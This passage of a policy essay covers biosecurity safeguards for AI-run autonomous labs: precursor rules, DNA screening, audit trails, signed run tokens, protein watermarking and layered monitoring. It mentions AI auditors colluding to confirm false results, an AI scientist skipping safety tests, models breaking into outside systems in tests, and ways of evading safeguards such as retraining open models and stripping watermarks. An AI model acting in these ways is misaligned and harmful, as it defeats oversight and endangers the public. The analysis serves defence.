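The United Nations has moved in this direction. In March 2022 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the UN body that votes on listings, adopted a resolution on designer precursors and other unlisted chemicals. The International Narcotics Control Board has also recommended controlling families and derivatives of listed precursors. In March 2024 the Board recommended listings that directly applied the resolution, which introduced proactive scheduling at UN level. The European Commission says that the United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and, more recently, China have extended controls to families or derivatives.

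The burden falls on lawful trade. The European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, an official summary of the proposal, lists pharmaceuticals, batteries, textiles, water treatment and dyes among the industries that depend on drug precursors. Companies told the Commission that they could accept a ban on designer precursors, but wanted each banned substance clearly identified, ideally by a registry number that software can read. A family rule makes this difficult because many of the chemicals it covers may have no number. A small distributor that now checks numbers against a list would need a chemist or software that can interpret chemical structures.

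The Commission compared a narrow and a broad version. The narrow one allows a limited number of precise changes to each base molecule. The broad one allows many more and requires a special licence for every use of a designer precursor. The Commission chose the narrow version. It expected the two to reduce illegal production by about the same amount, but the broad one would cost more to enforce, and some governments doubted they could cope with it.

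Even that would raise enforcement costs by about 10%. Companies would also pay a one-off total of about €7.7 million to make sure they don't sell any of the newly listed chemicals. That averages just under €2,000 for each of the roughly 4,000 companies that held a licence or registration to trade in precursors in the EU in 2023. The Commission expects simpler paperwork elsewhere in the law to outweigh these costs and save about €25 million a year overall. All these estimates come from the Commission, which wants the law, and the savings depend on an electronic system that does not exist yet.

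### The EU's revision and what it would mean for a lab

*Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (Bąkowski, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the proposal as an attempt to make the rules more adaptable and less burdensome for companies and authorities. The proposal would ban designer precursors by default. Researchers could still use small quantities after notifying the national authority, and larger quantities with a licence. If someone discovers a legitimate use for a banned chemical, the Commission and member governments would consider moving it to another category or exempting it.

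Two parliamentary committees backed the ban by 85 votes to four, with six abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). They also want companies to report suspicious transactions, thefts and significant disappearances involving unlisted precursors. Under their version, a country could temporarily restrict a new chemical that poses a serious or imminent threat, and the Commission would have three months to assess whether the whole EU should act. Online marketplaces would have to verify a seller's authorisation before publishing a listing.

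Cuomo (2026) reports in *Consiglio UE* that the Council, which represents the member governments, agreed its own negotiating position on November 4, 2026. Parliament and the Council must agree on a common text before any of this becomes law.

The research exemption would suit a university chemist who plans to study one compound for a year. It suits an autonomous lab less well, because a model exploring variations on a molecule could propose a banned one overnight without anyone planning it. The lab's software would have to recognise the molecule's family, stop, and wait for a person to notify the authority. Software could do this because the rules for each family would be precise enough to program. This would also be a reasonable condition for keeping the exemption, provided the authority responds quickly when it has questions.

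Family listing extends control to chemicals closely related to listed ones, but each chemical is still assessed separately. It does not cover ordinary chemicals with large lawful markets, whatever someone plans to make from them.

### Predicting what a sequence does

The comparable idea for DNA is to judge a sequence by its likely function as well as its resemblance to something on a list. CSIS counts 63 regulated agents and toxins on the main American list, and about 150 items including export controls. It argues that AI could eventually design dangerous sequences that match none of them. In published tests, screening tools were worse at recognising some AI-redesigned sequences than natural ones, and developers then improved the tools.

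CSIS proposes standard, AI-based screening software that sorts orders into tiers by the predicted function of their sequences. A sequence that probably does something dangerous would get a thorough review, while a routine one would pass quickly even if it came from a listed organism. If the predictions were good, this would reduce both misses and false alarms, which a stricter similarity threshold cannot do.

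The predictions are the weak point. CSIS mentions a biological AI model that reportedly judged with 90% accuracy whether mutations in a gene related to breast cancer were benign or possibly harmful. That result is impressive, but it concerns a well-studied human gene and the health of the person who carries it. It doesn't show how well software would judge an unfamiliar sequence that could do harm in another organism.

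An accuracy of 90% would also be far too low for screening. If 10 in a million orders were dangerous, as in the earlier example, software with a 10% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate would catch nine of them and flag about 100,000 harmless orders. Only about one in 11,000 flagged orders would be dangerous. Suppliers could use such predictions to decide which existing flags to review first, but hardly to refuse orders.

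Even perfect function-prediction software would correctly pass a part that does nothing dangerous by itself, because the part has no dangerous function to predict. Better prediction would therefore help most with a single sequence whose danger is disguised, and much less with a project whose parts are dangerous only in combination.

### Reviewing a whole workflow

The most direct response is to review the whole project instead of its parts. The Federation of American Scientists wants security across the whole path from digital design to physical biology, and calls sequence screening a "narrow" slice of it. It favours making a single federal agency responsible for this. As a first step, Section 6 of the Senate bill would have the White House identify gaps in biosecurity oversight and plan how to consolidate it.

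Inside a lab, a reviewer would read the stated aim, the purchases, the experiment files and the results together, and ask whether they make sense as one project. This is easier in an autonomous lab because its software already records most of this information, whereas in a traditional lab some of it exists only in a scientist's memory. The reviewer would need the results because they determine what the model tries next, so a project that was harmless when somebody approved it can change direction several times in a month.

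Checking more steps gives more opportunities for a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless steps, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that a harmless project of *n* steps gets at least one flag is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With a 1% false alarm rate per step, a project of 50 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. At 200 steps the chance is 87%. A lab that stopped every flagged project would stop most of its long ones. The reviewer therefore has to use the context to dismiss flags as well as raise them, which requires understanding the science.

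Companies will object to giving anyone access to a complete workflow, because it reveals the idea, the failed attempts and the result, while a single DNA order reveals only a fragment of a research programme. For a drug company, that information may be most of what the programme is worth. An internal reviewer would keep it inside the company but would be reviewing their own employer. An outside reviewer would be more independent but would have to keep the data secure and sign a strict confidentiality agreement, and probably couldn't work for a competitor.

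In a cloud lab, the client, the model's developer and the lab each hold part of this information, so nobody may be able to see all of it. A client could also legitimately use a lab for part of a project and do the rest itself. Reviewing the whole workflow is therefore realistic mainly where one organisation runs most of the loop, or where a contract gives the lab the right to ask what a job is for. It would be sensible to reserve such reviews for labs that could make something seriously dangerous, since a lab that only mixes dyes would gain little from them.

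### How much to disclose

People who design these checks have to decide how much to publish about them. Publishing exactly what a screening tool misses would help a malicious customer as much as the developer who has to fix it, and fixes take time to reach every supplier. Monrad and colleagues want to preserve "strategic ambiguity" about which suppliers are lax for the same reason. Authorities that control chemicals also withhold some information. When the European Commission published its 2020 evaluation of the drug precursor rules, it did not release an accompanying document, for security reasons.

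The objection is that secrecy makes outside testing harder. If a supplier doesn't reveal how it screens, its customers, competitors and independent researchers can't show that it screens badly. Secrecy also protects careless companies, which have the most to lose from a public comparison. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security, so if only insiders can examine a tool, very few people will look for its mistakes. Outsiders can find a lot when they have the data, as the A-Lab dispute showed.

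Separating the kinds of information involved resolves part of the disagreement. A malicious user learns very little from a tool's overall miss rate but could learn a lot from the list of sequences it missed. The public could see from NIST's tests that the six tools were fairly good on clear examples, but NIST identified them only by letter, so a supplier choosing between them could not tell which missed the most.

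Vetted testers offer another way to get outside scrutiny. SecureBio found the weakness in an early version of OpenAI's flagship model because OpenAI gave it access that the public doesn't have. SecureBio published the finding after OpenAI had corrected the model. Computer security researchers often do the same, reporting a flaw privately and describing it publicly once it has been fixed. This approach works less well for biology, where some weaknesses may have no quick fix and a dangerous design stays dangerous after the software improves.

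The best compromise is probably to publish error rates, test methods and the names of the tools that pass, but to give details of the failures only to developers and vetted testers. Someone other than the suppliers would have to choose the testers, because suppliers could exclude their critics.

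## How the two kinds of monitoring work together

An overseer can't tell how well two checks work together from their individual error rates alone. If both miss the same things, they protect a lab little better than one would. Output monitoring and artifact monitoring are a promising pair because they rely on different evidence, and many conditions that disable one leave the other working.

| | Output monitoring | Artifact monitoring |
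|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Requests, answers, reasoning, tool calls and experiment files | Orders, customers, stocks and finished products |
| When it acts | Mostly before a robot moves | Before delivery for orders, after the run for products |
| Whom it covers | Users of models whose developers run checks, and clients of labs that check files | Customers of suppliers that screen, whichever model they use, and labs that test their products |
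| What it costs | A little computing for each item, plus staff time for each flag | By British estimates, about £1 for a routine gene order and over £70 for a flagged one; no public figure for outside tests of products |
| How it fails | The text is wrong, or a harmful request looks ordinary | The item is on no list or looks harmless alone, or nobody tests the sample |
| If the model is misaligned | Its own explanations become unreliable, but separate checks on its tool calls and files still work | It still works, unless the model answers the supplier's questions or interprets the results |
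| If someone steals the model | The developer's checks disappear, but a lab can still check files | It still works |
| If someone runs the model without safeguards | Refusals and classifiers disappear, but a lab can still check files | It still works |

The last two rows depend less on whether a check reads text or tests materials than on who runs it.

Many biological design tools are already outside their developers' control. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those it classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Many of these tools work directly on sequences or structures instead of conversation, so they cannot detect a user's intent or refuse a request.

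There is some evidence that the two kinds of monitoring measure different things. The review describes a benchmark, SPIKE-Bench, in which a language model's refusals were a poor guide to the predicted risk of the protein sequences it wrote. A developer that tested only refusals would therefore learn little about the sequences, which a DNA supplier could screen directly.

### What a second layer adds

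Suppose one layer misses a share *p* of dangerous projects and another misses a share *q*. The chance that both miss the same project is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. If a miss in one layer has no bearing on a miss in the other, *r* is zero and the chance is simply *pq*. A positive *r* means that a project that gets past one layer is more likely than average to get past the other.

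Take a first layer that misses 20% and a second that misses 10%. Then *pq* is 2% and the square root is 0.12.

| Correlation | Both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 50% |

The correlation can't exceed 0.67 in this example, because the projects that both layers miss can't outnumber those the second layer misses. At that limit, every project that gets past the second layer also gets past the first. The first layer then catches nothing that the second would miss, though it may stop some projects earlier.

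Reducing the correlation can lower the joint miss rate more than improving one layer. At a correlation of 0.25, halving the first layer's miss rate to 10% would lower the joint miss rate from 5% to 3.25%. Removing the correlation without changing either layer's miss rate would lower it to 2%.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this correlation for an autonomous lab. A lab could estimate it by running harmless test cases that should trigger both layers and counting how many get past both. With 300 such cases and the miss rates above, the lab would expect about six joint misses if the correlation were zero and 15 if it were 0.25.

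The lab also has to decide what to do when only one layer flags a project. Suppose each layer wrongly flags 1% of harmless projects and their errors are independent. If either flag leads to a review, reviewers will examine about 1,990 of every 100,000 harmless projects. If a review requires both flags, they will examine only about 10, but the lab will miss 28% of dangerous projects, more than either layer misses alone. A better compromise is to let either layer pause a project and use evidence from the other to decide how thoroughly to investigate.

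### Why different checks miss the same projects

Shared reference lists are one cause. If a model's classifier, a lab's file check and a DNA supplier all use the same list to define what is dangerous, all three can miss a hazard that the list omits. Checks can also share a method. The September review traces several known weaknesses in DNA screening to a reliance on similarity to known hazards instead of biological function. Similarity searches become less discriminating as scientists add more relatives of known pathogens to the reference databases. A second screening tool that works the same way would help less than its own miss rate suggests.

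Shared models cause a similar problem. A lab might use copies of one model to design an experiment, review the file and interpret the measurements. If the model misunderstands a hazard, all three copies are likely to make the same mistake. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) also considers deliberate collusion, in which an AI auditor agrees to confirm a false result in return for part of the payment. The paper suggests choosing auditors at random, hiding whose work they are checking, and withholding payment until an independent laboratory has reproduced the result. These measures would make collusion harder, but a randomly chosen copy of the same model would still be likely to miss the same hazards.

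A lab that evaluates its own results can repeat an assumption from its plan when it interprets its measurements, as the A-Lab did. An insider is a more direct threat, because an administrator who can change the file check, the stock records and the choice of samples could defeat all three checks even if they share no software.

The two layers' misses can also be correlated because would-be misusers differ in skill. In an invented example, four in five are beginners, and the layers miss 5% and 1% of their projects. The rest are experts, and the layers miss 80% and 46% of theirs. The average miss rates are still 20% and 10%, and the misses are independent within each group. But the joint miss rate is 7.4%, almost entirely because of the experts, rather than the 2% expected if misses were independent overall. A lab should therefore measure joint misses separately for simple and sophisticated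 attempts.

### Records that follow a design

Several proposals would connect the two kinds of monitoring, so that someone examining an order or a product could trace it back to the software that designed it. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, a RAND paper by Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), proposes a tamper-evident record that would follow a design from one tool to the next. The documentation is now easy to alter and differs between tools, so a DNA supplier can't easily tell how a customer arrived at an unfamiliar sequence.

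The proposal combines three established techniques. The first is hash chaining. A hash function H converts a file of any size into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Each new record includes the code of the previous one:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Changing the third record therefore changes its code and every code after it. Hardware-bound signing links the record to a particular machine by signing it with a key locked inside that machine. A shared log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete old ones, so a designer can't quietly replace the whole chain with one that looks more harmless.

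A supplier could use such a record to check which tools produced the sequence and how the customer edited it. The same record could go with the DNA to an autonomous lab, where an inspector could compare the finished product with the original design. Software could write most of the entries, so the scientist would have little extra work.

But the signatures would show only that nobody had changed a statement of purpose since the customer wrote it, so an intact record could still be false. People who use tools without logging would have no record to submit, and until most honest customers have one, a missing record will be weak evidence of anything.

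The three techniques already work in other fields, but the combined system for biological design is still a proposal. Berke and colleagues consider the institutional obstacles greater than the technical ones, because nobody is responsible for running the shared log, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and few organisations have the staff to review the records. They therefore recommend designing the governance before spending more on technology, and want groups of DNA suppliers to try voluntary submission.

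NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested that design tools could sign data about the design process and share it with DNA suppliers, who might use it to infer what the user intended. NTI (2025) proposed an exchange that would send a design's origin, editing history and intended use along with the DNA order. NTI and the company Lattice Automation are now developing a standard for such data.

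### Signed permission to run

Approving an experiment file protects a lab only if the machine then runs that file and no other. Tomašev and colleagues propose security hardware for desktop DNA machines and small automated chemistry machines, so that the machines would not start without a signed token from a certified source. The new American policy will require something similar for newly made DNA synthesizers. Tomašev and colleagues' proposal would also cover chemistry, where no comparable rule exists.

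One way to implement it would be:

1. The lab's software sends the final instructions to an independent checker.
2. If the checker approves them, it signs their hash, together with the machine's identity and an expiry time.
3. The machine calculates the hash of the instructions it is about to run and compares it with the signed one.
4. If the two differ, the signature is invalid or the token has expired or already been used, the machine does not start.

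The checker would need to sign the instructions that reach the machine, which in the GPT-5 experiment were a translation of the model's file. It also matters who holds the signing key, because if the lab can sign its own files, the token shows only that the lab approved them. A signature also can't show that a bottle contains what its label says.

For cloud labs, Tomašev and colleagues also propose an independent AI system that would predict the structure and function of each sequence a client's agent submits. If the predicted risk exceeded a limit, the order would stop and people would review it. They warn that a malicious user could design a sequence to mislead the system, and recommend using several models and updating them continually. Predictions of biological function are still too unreliable to be the only basis for approving or refusing orders. The paper reports no working version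 of either the tokens or the AI system.

Delley and colleagues are closer to having the software such a scheme would need, because their VERID simulator already checks commands before real robots run them. Their proposed biosecurity extension would track the composition of each liquid through every step. Software could then detect that a protocol makes new DNA or RNA without relying on a declaration from the model.

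### Marking proteins that AI has designed

*SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of watermarking methods from Google DeepMind for synthetic biology. A watermark is a hidden pattern that someone with the right key can detect. The design tool creates this pattern in a protein through its choice of amino acids. A DNA supplier could then confirm that an unfamiliar sequence came from a particular tool, ideally one with safeguards against misuse.

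A simplified scheme, not DeepMind's algorithm, shows how this can work. Suppose several amino acids would do equally well at each of 100 positions in a protein. A secret key divides them into two equal groups, differently at each position, and the tool picks from the first group 70% of the time. An unmarked protein would contain about 50 amino acids from the first group and a marked one about 70. Only about one in 25,000 unmarked proteins would contain 70 or more by chance, so a supplier with the key could be fairly confident that a protein with that many was marked. Short proteins are harder to mark reliably. With only 25 positions, a marked protein would contain about 18 amino acids from the first group, and about 2% of unmarked proteins would contain at least that many.

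The main worry was that changing amino acids might stop a protein from working. DeepMind tested this in the laboratory with binders, which are proteins designed to attach to a particular target. *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the tests covered three targets, including part of the coronavirus spike protein. The marked designs bound as often and as tightly as unmarked ones, and their sequences were as varied. These results are a clear advance on DNAMark and CentralMark, two earlier methods for marking DNA that the September review describes as tested only on computers. But binders for three targets are a small sample of what proteins do.

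DeepMind has also built a watermark into AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules. Anyone who runs that version gets coordinates with a mark that survives small changes to them. DeepMind calls detection near-perfect, although Pogorelec notes that its announcement gives no rate. In early tests with researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, viruses that infect bacteria still worked with watermarked genomes.

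The watermark is especially relevant to an autonomous lab because DeepMind says it can be checked on the physical protein after synthesis. An inspector could read the protein's amino acid sequence and confirm that it carries the mark of the tool named in the experiment file. That would link the protein to a model's output without relying on the lab's own records.

DeepMind acknowledges that making the watermark resist deliberate tampering is still an unsolved problem. Experts told Live Science (*Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation*) that the same AI technologies that add a watermark can also remove it. Removal matters less if suppliers use the mark only as reassurance that an order is honest, because a malicious customer who removes it loses that benefit. Natural proteins and designs from other tools have no mark either, so suppliers could not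 treat every unmarked order as suspicious. Forgery would be more serious because a false mark could get a dangerous design an easier review.

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio as a proof of concept that doesn't itself prevent misuse, and recommends combining it with sequence screening, design records and customer checks. James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, who gave early feedback on the work, told DeepMind that watermarking could strengthen screening. For now, watermarking is most likely to help by reducing false alarms. It would reduce misses only indirectly, by giving reviewers more time for orders with no good explanation.

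### Which layer should come first

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to rely on a single layer. CSIS concludes that no single intervention is sufficient, and the September review recommends several layers for the same reason. People disagree about which layer should get money, staff and legal force first.

Supporters of controlling physical supply point out that a design can't poison or infect anyone until somebody makes it. The September review calls DNA synthesis the natural place for a safeguard. Studies of beginners offer some support. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve their ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a separate study of biology tasks on a computer, beginners with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Models have improved considerably since then, and an autonomous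 lab supplies the practical skill those beginners lacked. In one set of experiments, a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA using scripts written by an OpenAI model. If skill becomes less of a barrier, access to materials will matter more.

But supply controls leave large gaps. They do little about poisons made from ordinary reagents, organisms already in a lab's freezer or older DNA machines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) adds that companies sell some biological production kits without checking who is buying them or why. It proposes that all vendors check their customers and that more capable products face stricter rules. Each of these gaps needs its own solution.

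The advantage of putting model safeguards first is that they act earliest. A model can refuse requests in chemistry as well as biology, including those for projects that use only unlisted materials. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes identifying threats, testing models against them, adding safeguards and monitoring use. For biological design tools, the September review describes control over access as the most important model safeguard, because a developer can't enforce the others after releasing the model.

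This approach fails for models that are already public, and technical fixes for them have had limited success. The developers of Evo 2, an open model that writes genomes, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later retrained it and recovered a modest amount of the missing ability. A newer technique makes such retraining less effective, but informed attackers have recovered some abilities despite it. Model safeguards are also weak against an expert who asks only routine questions. Google DeepMind does not rely on them alone. It supports the Senate bill that would make DNA screening mandatory, according to the trade publication AI News.

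Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, puts more weight on the customer. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he recalls that the people who wrote the first American screening guidance wanted to know what customers were ordering and why. They knew more about the first question and did much less about the second. In hindsight, he would have invited people who understood logistics and the relationships between customers and vendors. Feldman and colleagues argue similarly for checking the users of AI design tools. Sentinel Bio is supporting a know-your-customer system called BioTrust, which NTI thinks could work alongside watermarks and design records.

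Knowing the customer is the best way to distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone with no reason to order part of a virus. It works less well when a government uses a real institute as cover, or when a trusted employee turns dangerous. It does almost nothing to stop an honest customer's AI agent from ordering something harmful by mistake.

Others would put more effort into what happens after prevention fails. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), builds its strategy around detection, medical readiness and recovery, though it also includes a long chapter on prevention. Wastewater monitoring and rapid vaccine development work whether an outbreak came from an autonomous lab, a traditional lab or nature, so they are easier to justify than a safeguard whose value depends on guessing how often people will attempt an attack. Google DeepMind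 is also using its AlphaEvolve system to make genetic surveillance cheaper, and its sister company Isomorphic Labs has a unit for designing treatments during new outbreaks.

Detection begins only after something has escaped. It may save many lives in an epidemic that spreads over weeks, but it comes too late for the first people infected, and a vaccine won't help the victims of a fast-acting poison. Surveillance also has gaps. The September review mentions uneven coverage, incomplete reference databases and public-health agencies without enough resources. Good medical preparation is worth having in any case, but a lab can't use it to decide which experiments to stop.

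The disagreement is easier to settle for one lab than for a whole country. A company that runs its own model and employs all its users already knows who they are and can read their requests. It would gain most from having an outsider test its products, because all its other checks depend on the company itself. A cloud lab open to the public can inspect its own files and stocks, but may know little about its remote clients or their models. Checking customers would probably help it more than adding another filter on the files. Governments have to cover both kinds of lab, as well as people who use neither. For governments, the strongest case is for making DNA screening universal first, because the tools already exist and suppliers can apply them without cooperation from AI developers.

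### If the model is untrustworthy

AI control means safeguards that work even if the model is untrustworthy. Biosecurity offers a useful precedent, because DNA suppliers have long had to consider that a customer may be lying, so their software checks the sequence itself.

A safeguard of this kind needs evidence that the model can't write or alter. A DNA sequence meets that condition if the machine makes exactly what the checker approved. So does a measurement by an outside laboratory on a sample that an inspector chose. A notebook entry doesn't meet it, nor does a customer declaration that an agent filled in. Sensor readings and stock records may meet it, depending on whether the model can change the software that stores them.

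An autonomous lab can cause harm even if its model doesn't intend any. The September review points out that a lab told to optimise a poorly defined goal could make something hazardous while following its instructions. Tomašev and colleagues worry that an AI scientist pursuing efficiency might skip a safety test and go straight to testing on animals. A reviewer looking for malicious intent in the model's reasoning would find none in either case. A rule requiring the safety test, or a measurement of the product, could still stop the work.

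To limit the damage, the review recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs, isolating its tools, and requiring a person to authorise steps that affect safety. Developers should also test the agent together with its software and equipment, because the tools can enable some assistance that the model alone would refuse to give. As the volume of work grows, people will find it harder to review these steps well. Tomašev and colleagues warn about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough thought, and want software to resolve minor cases so that experts can concentrate on serious ones. That would help only if the software deciding which cases are minor did not miss the same problems as the model.

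An untrustworthy model also differs from a malicious customer in scale. Screening calculations usually assume that dangerous orders are rare and unrelated, but a fault in a widely used model could affect many labs at once. Such a fault would be worse for public safety but easier to detect. Suppose it led to one dangerous product in each of 50 labs, and each lab tested a random 2% of its products. Each lab would have a 2% chance of testing its dangerous product, but the chance that at least one lab did so would be 64%. The other labs would benefit only if that lab reported the result quickly and the report identified the model.

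These concerns are still mostly extrapolated from AI safety research outside biology. The review found no laboratory incident in which a biological AI agent had shown such failures. Claude's break-ins to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests make it unwise to assume that models will stay within their limits, but they don't show how often a model would make something dangerous. The review recommends that evaluations test whether people can interrupt an agent and recover from a failed action. Switching off the model is not enough in a laboratory, because a reaction may keep heating up and cells will keep growing after the software stops.
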